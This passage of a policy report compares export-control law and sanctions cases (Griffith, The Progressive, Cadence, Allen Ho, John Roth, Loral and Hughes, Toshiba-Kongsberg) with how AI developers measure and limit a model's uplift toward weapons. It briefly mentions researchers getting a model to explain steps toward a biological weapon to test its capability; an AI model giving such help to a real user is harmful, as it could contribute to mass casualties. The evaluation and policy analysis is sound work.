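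Griffith pleaded guilty, so no jury considered the question. He received 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. The department said he tailored his presentations to the audience and answered specific questions from people he understood to work for the North Korean government. Inner City Press reported that the judge cut the sentence to 56 months in July 2024. By April 2025, Griffith had moved to a halfway house, according to CoinDesk (2025).

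The Griffith case shows that prosecutors will treat a tailored talk as part of an illegal service, but his plea doesn't establish that explaining public facts to a particular audience is illegal by itself. The department also accused Griffith of planning cryptocurrency transfers between North and South Korea and trying to recruit other Americans to provide services. Judge Castel had pointed out that evidence of a wider plan might be enough to convict even if the talk was exempt.

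### The free-speech objections

Soon after Griffith's arrest, Just Security's *Recent North Korea Sanctions Arrest Raises Questions About Free Speech Rights* objected that prosecutors were calling a transfer of information a "service". The complaint's example of a technical discussion concerned two terms that many web pages and videos explain. Congress said in 1994 that it wanted to protect the flow of information "without regard to the type of information, its format, or means of transmission". The exemption covers few conversations if they lose that protection when somebody asks a question.

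Judge Castel partly answered this in his order, noting that lawyers, accountants and technology advisers provide their services largely through words. Exempting everything that conveys information would therefore leave very little of a ban on services. Both points seem right, so neither label settles the matter, and someone still has to say what the speaker did for the listener beyond passing on the information.

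Griffith also argued that the prosecution violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judge Castel assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict speech as little as possible. He thought the rules passed, because they concerned a single country, exempted existing information, let people apply for a licence, and punished only wilful violations. (Amirnazmi had not raised a free-speech challenge at all.)

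The order relied partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, including by giving them legal training. People could still advocate for those groups independently, but not in coordination with them. The Justice Department had drawn a similar line in 1981 when it discussed *Edler*.

A newer objection is that the rulings in *Amirnazmi* and *Griffith* both deferred to OFAC's reading of the exemption under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, and courts now have to interpret such laws for themselves.

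In *Get Your Popcorn Ready*, a 2024 article for lawyers, Kamaraju and Wiltse expect OFAC to have more difficulty defending its position. They cite two 2020 rulings that blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok even though the government asked for deference. One judge reasoned that a video already exists when it is posted, because users can finish it beforehand. The other thought the exemption applied whether or not the videos existed beforehand, because the restrictions would have shut down a platform for expression.

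Huang (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, argues that courts should review OFAC's interpretations much as they review those of ordinary regulators, while still deferring to the government on immediate threats. The earlier rulings are still precedents, but a court starting afresh might struggle to derive an exception for bespoke work from a law about "any information or informational materials". An evaluator may still find the distinction useful for describing help accurately, whether or not it has a basis in the statute.

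### An article anyone could have bought

Assembling information can matter even when the result isn't tailored to one recipient. In 1979, the US government sued *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote the article, had no access to classified documents and worked from public sources and interviews.

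The case arose under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain information about nuclear weapons regardless of who produces it. The magazine argued that the information was already public. The government disagreed, and also argued that someone could create a secret by combining pieces of public information.

Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban in March 1979. He found that some of the article's ideas were not public, and he thought Morland had needed skill to recognise and understand the relevant material even where it was public. He didn't believe the article alone would let anyone build a weapon, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article in November. No appeal court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

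Judge Warren judged partial help by how much time it would save a particular kind of recipient. He relied on written statements from experts who disagreed with each other, and had nothing like a controlled trial to draw on.

A magazine article is highly standardised information, so it would fall within the sanctions exemption as *Amirnazmi* describes it. Under the EAR it would count as published information. Of these systems, only secrecy law counted the author's selection and synthesis against publication, and the judge in that case also had other grounds for the ban.

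### Whether the recipient could get it elsewhere

Export control law has one procedure that looks a lot like setting a baseline, the foreign availability review under Part 768 of the EAR. BIS assesses whether a country can actually get an item of similar quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. An exporter can start a review by submitting evidence, either about the control in general or about a licence that BIS has refused.

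The foreign availability test is harder to meet than the exclusion for published information because it requires sufficient quantity, while a single library copy is enough to end the control on information. If a country wants 200 machine tools of a certain kind and the only foreign manufacturer can supply ten a year, the American control still has most of its effect.

If these reviews had applied to the QRS-11 sensor, reviewers would have properly tested Boeing's argument by asking how many sensors an enemy could get without buying an airliner, and how good they were. Even after a finding of foreign availability, though, the President can keep a control in place for national security reasons.

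Quantity matters more for help than for information, which can be copied at almost no cost. A retired specialist who answers one question a week on an internet forum is a public source of advice, but a few persistent users could take up all the answers. An AI model can answer thousands of people at once. An evaluator who assumed that everyone in the baseline group could consult the specialist would badly overstate the help the public already had.

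A foreign availability review and an evaluation baseline also describe different recipients. A review concerns what a country can obtain, and a government can send buyers abroad and hire people to check what they bring back. The novices in Active Site's trial had only an internet connection and their own time. A beginner who doesn't know what to search for might be very unlikely to find a published paper that a government laboratory could readily find and use.

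California's AI law SB 53 has an exclusion for public information. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes risks from information a model provides if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

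The last condition stops a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a competitor's. OpenAI's 2021 baseline serves a similar purpose, and its fixed date avoids a gap in the California version. People increasingly post text that AI models wrote, and a developer could arguably cite a web page of such text as a source other than a foundation model.

The phrase "in a substantially similar form" is closer to the problem of tailored help than anything in the EAR's definition of published information, but the law doesn't define the phrase. If a model combines facts scattered across forty papers into one clear set of instructions, a developer could argue that the information is public, and a critic could argue that the form isn't similar. The law also uses "assistance" to describe the risk but "information" to describe the exclusion, so one could argue that some assistance falls outside the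 exclusion even when all of its facts are public.

### What a helper can add to public facts

Suppose the owner of an antique clock wants to repair it and finds twelve sets of instructions online, each for a different mechanism. Only one set fits this clock, and the owner can't tell which. Each attempt with the wrong instructions has a 10 percent chance of ruining the clock for good.

If the owner tries them in random order, the chance of reaching the right instructions with the clock still intact is

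(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.60.

A helper who looks at a photograph of the clock and names the right page raises this to 100 percent, assuming the owner can then follow that page. The helper provides an uplift of 40 percentage points without adding any technical fact that wasn't already online.

The export control tests would give different results for this helper. Under the EAR's exclusion, the help would not count, because all the instructions are public. If the clock were a military item and its owner a foreign company, the ITAR would generally require approval. Under *Amirnazmi*, the instructions would be standardised, but advice about this owner's clock looks bespoke. SB 53's exclusion plainly covers the instructions, but whether it covers the recommendation depends on what counts as a similar form.

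Putting steps in order can help in the same way. Five steps can go in 120 orders, and an unordered list doesn't show which order works. In practice this help usually adds less, because most manuals give the order and common sense rules out many of the alternatives.

Correcting mistakes is different, because the correction depends on what the person has just done. The rule that a wheel has to sit flat on its shaft may be in every textbook, but the fact that this owner has put the third wheel in upside down is not. An evaluator who compared a model's answer with the published literature sentence by sentence could find every principle there and still miss the diagnosis that saved the repair.

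In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI had no advantage on the long virology task, possibly because everyone already had the key paper. If that is the reason, a good part of the models' usual value on such tasks lies in finding the right public document. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same task without the paper, so their results can't confirm this.

Selection helps only if it is right often enough. Suppose the clock owner's helper names the correct page half the time. If the owner tries that page first and then goes back to the others, the chance of success is still about 78 percent. An owner who trusts the helper and tries only that page succeeds half the time, which is worse than having no helper. Participants in Active Site's trial faced a version of this problem when models gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA.

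## Help controlled because of its purpose

An American company can ship an ordinary desktop computer to most of the world without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer will use the computer to design a biological weapon. Exporters call such rules catch-all controls because they cover unlisted goods, software and know-how based on what the recipient will do with them. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the United States introduced these controls in the early 1990s for widely available items useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

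### The covered end use

BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* is a catch-all control on exports for the design, development, production, stockpiling, operation or repair of these weapons, among other activities. The regulation joins the activities with "or", so any one is enough, whereas the rule for "use" technology requires all six activities in its own list. The control applies worldwide, so it would cover a weapons programme in an allied country. No licence exceptions are available, not even the one for low-value orders.

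The size of the contribution matters only once someone applies for a licence. BIS then considers how significant the export would be to the weapons work, along with the specific end use, the importing country's nonproliferation record and any assurances offered. It refuses the licence if the export would make a "material contribution".

A trivial item can therefore require an application, but whether BIS must refuse the application depends on how much the item would help. Judging how much an item would help is much closer to what an AI evaluator does than deciding whether it requires an application. The section doesn't define "material" or give an example of a contribution too small to count.

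### What counts as knowledge

The catch-all depends on what the exporter knows, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids facts. The definition gives no percentage for a high probability. In 2004 the bureau proposed replacing the phrase and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition still has the old wording.

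Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer says unless it sees a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, which it must then investigate. If it can't explain the red flag and goes ahead anyway, it risks having had "knowledge" in the legal sense. The guidance also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling the sales force to discourage customers from discussing what they want the product for.

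A firm can have this knowledge even if no single employee has put the facts together. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty and settled with BIS over exports to China, in a resolution worth $140 million. The customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of a Chinese military university that had been on BIS's list of restricted parties since 2015. Carlson (2025) explains in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that BIS relied on what the company had "reason to know", not just what it actually knew.

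Clues about the customer were spread across Cadence. The customer's address closely matched one on the university's campus, and some local employees used the customer's and the university's names together in emails. Technical staff installed hardware at the university's sites. Finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for the customer. Nobody alleged that Cadence's only export control officer knew these things. In January 2019 Cadence obtained a letter from the customer promising that there was no prohibited use or user, but the letter did not protect the company.

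The Cadence case concerned a prohibited customer, not a weapons end use, but the definition of knowledge is the same for both.

### Support that "may assist or benefit"

A separate rule covers people who help a weapons programme without exporting anything from the United States. It applies to "US persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule's current statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

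The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires U.S. persons to have a licence to perform any contract, service or employment they know "may assist or benefit" certain weapons work. The rule applies everywhere for chemical and biological weapons, but depends on the country for missiles and nuclear explosives. Its examples include financing, transport, storage and conducting negotiations, so the help need not be technical. An accountant who knowingly kept the books of a biological weapons programme would presumably be covered.

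The rule is very broad because it combines "know" with "may". For it to apply, an engineer has to know what the programme is, or be aware of a high probability, but doesn't have to expect the advice to work. CSET notes that the rule covers even public information, because it controls the person's activity rather than the information.

In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) worry that uncertainty about the ban on assisting weapons development could discourage legitimate testing of AI models. For example, an American researcher might get a model to explain steps towards a biological weapon in order to find out whether it can. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not count as assisting weapons development, but BIS had not said so. They also read the ban as covering work inside the United States, whereas CSET lists purely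 domestic activity with no foreign person involved among the things export controls can't cover.

As with the catch-all for exports, BIS considers the size of the help when it reviews a license application. It denies the application if the support would make a "material contribution" to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. For support to military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China, the same section sets a presumption of denial, with no mention of how much the support would contribute.

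### When the government gives notice

BIS can also require a licence from someone who has no reason to suspect anything. It does this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction, or for sales of particular items to a particular customer. An official can give the notice orally, with a written version following within two working days. Companies that receive no letter must still follow the ordinary rules.

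The government can send a letter with less certainty than would count as "knowledge" for an exporter. For exports that might be used for chemical or biological weapons, BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk". For support by US persons, it only has to find that the activity "could involve" prohibited support. The lower standard makes some sense, since the government may have intelligence that it can't share with the exporter. But because the standard is lower, a letter is not evidence that the transaction would have helped anyone build a weapon.

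Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, often before announcing a wider restriction. The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 was probably based on the same power.

BIS can give notice to everyone at once by publishing a rule. In October 2022 it told all US persons that they needed a licence for certain work supporting advanced chip production in China, because such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who services a machine in a covered chip factory may need a licence even if they know of no link to a weapon. CSET calls it a "critical topic of debate" whether chip production belongs under the same authority as weapons programmes.

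The European Union has a similar rule for advice. Its Regulation 2021/821 defines technical assistance as any technical support related to repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing, maintenance or another technical service. Before this regulation, some member states had national restrictions but the EU had no harmonised control, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

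Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains that, under the EU regulation, a provider of help with listed items needs authorisation if the authorities have said that the items are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the help needs authorisation. Under the American rule for US persons, knowledge creates the licence requirement directly. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, also mentions authorisation for technical assistance associated with unlisted items when those items are intended for weapons of mass destruction.

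### Allen Ho's network of engineers

Two criminal cases give a better idea of how small or early the help can be. In both, ordinary-looking technical help became illegal because of the project it served. Prosecutors brought the first case under the Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Department's Part 810, and the second under the State Department's controls on military items, rather than under the catch-all rules.

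Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American nuclear engineer, advised China General Nuclear Power Company, the largest nuclear power company in China. He also recruited American experts through his own consulting firm in Delaware to help the Chinese company with reactor components, fuel and software. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits anyone from "directly or indirectly" taking part in the production or development of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) abroad without authorisation. This prohibition can apply to work on civilian reactors. Prosecutors did not accuse Ho of helping to build a weapon.

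Much of the help listed in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2016) was modest. One engineer handed over three reports from an industry research institute. Others prepared slides or answered written questions about testing parts. One helped a Chinese employee find bugs in two programs that model nuclear fuel. The employee thanked him as "a real good teacher". Ho told a contact that the Chinese side wanted to "bypass the research stage" and go straight to final design and manufacturing.

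The indictment alleged a conspiracy to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material without authorisation, and a conspiracy to act as an unregistered agent of China. Ho pleaded guilty to the first charge in January 2017 and faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*. He received two years in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine. CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare.

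Prosecutors originally alleged that Ho intended to secure an advantage for China. King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017) reports that the plea left out this allegation, and that the defence said he only wanted to make money and reduce the cost of Chinese nuclear energy. The plea agreement did record that he knew the work needed authorisation. He could therefore be guilty of the offence he admitted without wanting to harm the United States or help China's government.

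The Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* says the help let the Chinese company design and make components more quickly and spend less time and money on research. Nobody published an estimate of the time saved, like the graders' figure in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams, and the offence didn't require one. The company already operated nuclear plants and had its own research institute, so it might have solved many of the same problems without this help. Because Ho pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether sending a few reports or fixing some software would have been enough on its own to convict him.

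### John Roth's drone research

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. In 2004 the US Air Force hired a company he partly owned to develop plasma devices that could help control small military drones. Roth worked as a consultant on the project, which had a design phase followed by a testing phase.

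Two of Roth's graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, gained access to data or equipment from the second phase. In May 2006 Roth also took project files to China, where he was giving lectures. He carried a weekly report on paper, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a proposal for a separate Defense Department project. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing's weapons division.

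A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. Courthouse News reported that he was the first person convicted in a case of this kind. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

On appeal, Roth argued that the research was at too early a stage for the export regulations to cover it. The project was going to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft before putting them on a military one, and he had left before they were on any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) because the regulations cover design and development as well as the finished product. The final goal was a military drone, so the regulations covered the early data and the test stand the team had built to collect it.

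Roth had one of the students email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account, so some of what he exported was read. But neither he nor anyone else opened the electronic files on the flash drive or the laptop during the trip. The court still upheld his conviction for exporting the laptop's copy of the proposal, because the offence was taking the information abroad without permission, whether or not anyone read it. An evaluator measuring uplift would give an unopened file a score of zero.

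The government had to prove that Roth acted wilfully. The Sixth Circuit held that this required him to know that his conduct was unlawful, but not to know that the data were on the Munitions List. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not convict Roth for a mistake or for conduct he believed in good faith was lawful. The evidence that he acted wilfully was strong. He had signed a contract acknowledging export controls on the second phase, and the university's export control officer had warned him not to take anything from that phase to China.

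Most other appeal courts that had considered the question of wilfulness took a similar view, although the Eighth Circuit had approved a jury instruction requiring the defendant to know that the item was listed. Neither standard required prosecutors to show that Roth meant to strengthen China's or Iran's armed forces.

### Why intent says little about the size of the help

"Intent" means different things in these rules. The catch-alls depend on knowing what the recipient will do. Roth's conviction depended on his knowing that the export was illegal, and Ho's plea did not include an intent to benefit China. An evaluator could not tell from any of these facts how much the recipient gained.

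How much a provider knows about a weapons programme can be unrelated to how much their help contributes to it. An accountant who knowingly works for the programme may be breaking the law while adding nothing to its technical ability. A chemistry teacher might teach a future weapons maker most of what they need without any reason to suspect it, and the catch-all would not apply. The accountant's case would be more serious under a test based on the provider's knowledge, but an uplift study would find that the teacher contributed more.

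Evaluators usually handle intent by assuming that the user wants to cause harm. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluators testing whether a model could help such a user at each stage of biological weapons development. The result doesn't depend on what the developer knew or wanted.

Even a longer list of convictions would be a poor sample for working out how much help is dangerous. Prosecutors need evidence of what the defendant knew, so they are more likely to bring a case when there are incriminating emails or ignored warnings, as there were with Ho and Roth. Someone who gave far more valuable help but left no such evidence may never be charged.

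It's possible to put intent and contribution into the same estimate of risk. Suppose a model has a million users, ten of whom want to carry out some harmful task, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The expected number of additional successes is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

If the developer keeps nine of the ten from getting help, the figure falls to 0.02, but the uplift for the remaining person is still 2 points. Export controls that depend on purpose mainly affect how many people get help, while capability evaluations estimate the uplift for each person who does.

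### Lessons for deployment safeguards

The purpose-based rules are more useful once a developer has to decide whom to serve and when to refuse. BIS's guidance on red flags, for example, lets most ordinary transactions go ahead and concentrates scrutiny on the odd ones. A developer could similarly ask more questions when a user's requests don't fit their stated purpose. The warning against self-blinding would apply to a developer that avoided looking for misuse so that it could say it had found none.

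The Cadence case suggests more specific precautions. A customer's written promise was not enough when other facts contradicted it, so a user's claim to be a vaccine researcher shouldn't be enough if the rest of the conversation suggests otherwise. Suspicious facts about a user may also be spread across billing records, several accounts and many chats, much as they were across Cadence's departments. Carlson adds that gaps in Cadence's systems meant several customers could still download controlled software after BIS had restricted them. An AI developer that bans a dangerous user therefore has to cut off the user's other means of access too.

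The comparison is weaker for a chatbot open to the public. Cadence could work out who its customer was from an address, a credit check and years of meetings. A chatbot's developer may have only an email address and a few questions from the user. Programmes that give vetted organisations access to a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, are closer to the transactions BIS had in mind.

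The knowledge standard is also hard to apply to a million users at once. If each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of planning serious harm, the developer has no good reason to suspect any particular person. But the chance that at least one of them is planning it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995 percent.

A developer can be almost certain that somebody will try to misuse the model without being aware of a "high probability" of misuse in any given conversation. BIS's guidance describes exporters looking at individual transactions, which suggests that near-certainty about users as a whole would not meet the standard, though it matters a great deal when a developer is deciding whether to release a model at all.

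## Cases where governments judged how much help was given

In most export control cases, prosecutors have to show that someone sent something without permission. They don't have to show that it helped the recipient. In two well-known cases, American officials also tried to estimate the benefit. One concerned advice that American satellite makers gave China about failed rocket launches, and the other concerned the sale of Japanese and Norwegian machinery to a Soviet shipyard. In both, officials had a fairly good record of what the recipient got, but they had to guess what would have happened without it.

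### Comments on a Chinese investigation

American companies began using Chinese rockets in the 1980s because American ones were in short supply, CBS News reported. Three Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites later failed. Hughes built the satellites lost in December 1992 and January 1995, and Loral built the one lost in February 1996.

Both companies took part in the Chinese investigations. Hughes blamed a Chinese-made cover that protected the satellite during launch. Loral became involved because insurers would not cover another launch until independent experts had reviewed China's explanation of the 1996 crash. At China's request, Loral vice president Wah Lim chaired the review committee. Its other members were engineers from Loral, Hughes and a European company, along with retired experts.

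The reviewers read the Chinese reports, asked questions and toured facilities, but supplied no hardware. Their written comments came to about 200 pages with minutes and appendices. They thought the Chinese explanation did not fit all the flight data, so they pointed to other possible causes and recommended tests to tell them apart.

Loral faxed the reviewers' report to China on May 10, 1996, without showing it to the US government. A month earlier, Stephen Bryen, an outside member of a security committee at Loral, had recommended sending any such report to the State Department first, but nobody told Lim. A Defense Department analyst learned of the report from a trade newspaper.

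By then Chinese engineers were about to start testing another possible cause. They finished in about a month, and in September China announced that this had brought the rocket down.

### Five assessments of the same advice

Several parts of the US government then assessed the reviewers' work, with rather different results.

| Date | Assessor | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | CIA | No significant missile know-how disclosed |
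| August 1996 | Defense Department | Potential for moderate harm; the reviewers "very likely" led China to the true cause |
| March 1997 | State Department | Could significantly improve the production and reliability of the rocket's guidance system |
| May 1997 | Defense Department's technology security office | Likely to make both rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable |
| July 1998 | Interagency team | China may have found the cause more quickly |

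The assessors answered partly different questions. The CIA considered only the reviewers' report and how it might help with ballistic missiles. The Defense Department also had the minutes of the meetings, and it asked whether the reviewers had solved China's problem with the rocket.

The Defense Department based its argument on the order of events. China had settled on one cause, the reviewers suggested others, and China then ran the relevant tests and changed its mind. This is fairly strong evidence that the advice mattered, because the tests were specific and began within about ten days. The department also thought China probably would not have run them otherwise, but this was an inference, since nobody outside China knew what its engineers had been planning.

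In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate. In a declassified report published in May 1999, the committee concluded that the reviewers had helped China identify the cause of the crash and make its rockets more reliable. The Senate Intelligence Committee held its own inquiry and cited press reports of a classified Pentagon analysis that found the help had harmed national security.

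The Cox Committee also compared the improvements China planned before and after the review. China presented one list in April 1996, just before the review, and a list of 44 a year later. Only two items on the later list clearly matched the earlier one, and the later list covered everything the reviewers had recommended. Loral replied that none of China's announced improvements resulted from its participation.

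Loral's claim is hard to believe in full, but the comparison proves less than it seems to. A list of improvements would probably have grown over a year of investigation anyway. Several of the reviewers' recommendations, such as better quality control, were also so general that almost any serious response to a crash would have included them.

Even if the advice improved the space rocket, it might not have improved China's missiles. The Cox Committee judged that the rocket's guidance system could be adapted for a mobile missile, while the interagency team thought the system was an unlikely choice for future long-range missiles. The team worried more that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, which might help with any later rocket or missile. A comment on the Cox findings in the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) described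 a possible gain in reliability, "but not range, payload, or accuracy".

Officials also examined Hughes's earlier work very late. An initial Defense Department assessment, cited in notes to the House Select Committee's report (1999), is dated December 7, 1998, nearly four years after the launch in question. The committee concluded that China could use what it learned from Hughes on future missiles, but acknowledged that a missile was unlikely to need such an elaborate cover.

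Spratt notes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that an early allegation of compromised American encryption technology turned out to be unfounded.

### What the critics disputed

Loral told the State Department in 1996 that its staff had acted in good faith and that the harm appeared minimal. Hughes said that its employees had made no unauthorised export. Both companies said they had never tried to hide their help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets*. China maintained that its scientists had found the cause of the 1996 crash independently.

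The most detailed outside criticism came from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) objected that the committee presumed guilt and treated possible military benefits as certain. Lewis Franklin, a retired aerospace executive and intelligence specialist, wrote their chapter on rockets.

Franklin mainly argued that China had some ability to find the fault in the Loral case itself. Its engineers had suspected the right part of the guidance system early on, then set it aside. Franklin also thought that some junior engineers must have been unhappy with an explanation that didn't fit the data. This is plausible, but nobody had interviewed those engineers, so Franklin's guess is no better supported than the Defense Department's guess that China would not have run the tests.

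Franklin accepted the interagency team's view that the review may have helped China find the cause more quickly. The remaining disagreement was about whether China would have found it without the review. Franklin read the Cox Committee as presuming that it wouldn't have, although the committee's wording was mostly more cautious. Neither side estimated how much time China had saved. A few weeks might have made little difference, while a year might have included several more launches and perhaps another crash.

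Johnston and colleagues point out that, in the case of the Hughes failures, nobody knew whether China's military missile engineers already had the relevant knowledge before 1992. After the first failure, the Chinese side strengthened the cover using its own method instead of the one Hughes had suggested. The next Hughes satellite flew successfully, but the one after that was lost the same way as the first. Anyone judging the effect of the help only by the advice given in 1993 would have overestimated it, and the successful launch alone would have made the problem look solved.

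Pressure from insurers also led to improvements. They had paid out almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures, and their refusal to cover the next launch forced China to accept an outside review. A review by European engineers alone might have satisfied the insurers and found the same weaknesses, giving China much of the benefit without any American breaking the rules.

China's later launch record doesn't show how much the American advice helped either. By October 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of such a run would be 0.9^28, or about 5 percent. At a 5 percent failure rate, it would be about 24 percent. So the rockets had probably become more reliable, but the improvement could have come from the American advice, China's own work, or both.

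### Settlements that left the question open

The Justice Department investigated the companies but brought no criminal charges, according to a company spokesman quoted by CBS News. The State Department pursued civil penalties under its rules on military items. Its officials considered the review an unlicensed defense service. They had already told Loral not to discuss failure investigations, in licences for two other launches. Johnston and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the companies needed a separate licence.

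Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, including $6 million to improve its compliance with export rules. It said that an employee had sent the report to China by mistake. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled later. According to SpaceNews, the State Department charged them with 123 violations in December 2002, and they agreed to pay $32 million the following March.

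According to the companies' announcement, published by Boeing (2003), $20 million of the $32 million was a cash penalty payable over seven years. Another $8 million was for strengthening their compliance programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology* reported that the companies admitted many of the violations.

The settlements did not establish how much China had gained. They didn't need to, because an agreement with China prohibited any assistance to improve the rocket, as the State Department (2003) explained in a January briefing.

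Congress acted before there was a settled estimate of how much help had been given. In September 1998, while the Cox Committee was still gathering evidence, legislators attached a rider to a defense bill. The rider returned commercial satellites to the State Department's stricter controls and required a licence for taking part in any launch failure investigation.

### Machines for a Leningrad shipyard

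The earlier case involved equipment, and officials made much larger claims about its effects. In 1979 Soviet trade officials sought large computer-controlled milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, provided the computer controls for about $2 million.

COCOM's rules allowed the sale only of controls that could guide movement along two axes at once, but the controls in this sale could guide nine. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both told their governments that they were exporting less capable equipment. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists four more machines, worth $10.7 million, that Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling equipment.

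There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, a dismissed employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to COCOM in December 1985. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence. If the second account is right, investigators risked giving the sale too much credit, because they were looking for an explanation for the quieter submarines and had found a dramatic one.

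When the case became public in 1987, American officials said the shipyard had used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Some people in Congress claimed the sale alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its former level.

Stephen Bryen, who later warned Loral about its report, was then the Pentagon official responsible for trade security. In an interview reprinted in the U.S. Air Force's *Current News Special Edition* (1988), Bryen said that the transfer did "explicit harm to our submarine detection capabilities". He still opposed the proposed sanctions against Toshiba, because Congress would be passing them after the offence.

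### A trend that had already begun

Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, collected the public evidence on whether the machines were to blame for quieter Soviet submarines. The submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the second half of the 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small changes had cut their noise by about 50 percent every three years.

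At the earlier rate, a fall to one-twentieth, or about 4.3 halvings, would take about 13 years. The trend alone could therefore account for the whole improvement if American officials were comparing submarines from the early 1970s with those of the mid-1980s. If the fall happened in the three years after the first machines arrived, the trend would explain only one halving, and something else would have to explain the remaining tenfold reduction. Both calculations assume that the two figures use the same measure of noise. Wicken found no agreed public assessment that settled which comparison was right.

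The timing of new submarine types also counts against the simplest account. Norway's chief of defence said several classes were quieter than older ones, but one of them, the Oscar class, appeared in 1981, about two years before the machines reached Leningrad.

Supporters of the claim had one piece of evidence that seemed stronger. American submarines had reportedly followed a noisy Soviet submarine to port and found it much quieter when it left. Comparing a submarine with itself removes the differences between classes. But a shipyard may change many things during a refit, and propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise. The evidence also came from a single submarine, and the public could not check the measurement.

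American officials disagreed about why Soviet submarines had become harder to find. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger emphasized the role of the machines. Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on a spy ring led by John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, which had passed secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Those secrets included the locations of American underwater listening equipment, which could have helped a submarine avoid detection without making it any quieter. Melvyn Paisley, another senior Navy official, said that most of the Soviet advances had not come from the United States, though manufacturing technology was an exception.

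### Knowing how, being able to, and doing it often

Wicken divides the machines' possible contribution into the knowledge needed to design a quiet propeller, the ability to make one, and the capacity to make many. The Soviet Union seems to have had the design already. Experts in Norway and the United States seemed to agree that Soviet workers could finish good propellers by hand, much as American yards still largely did. The machines probably helped most with capacity. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, and it could fit quieter propellers across the fleet much sooner if each one took less work.

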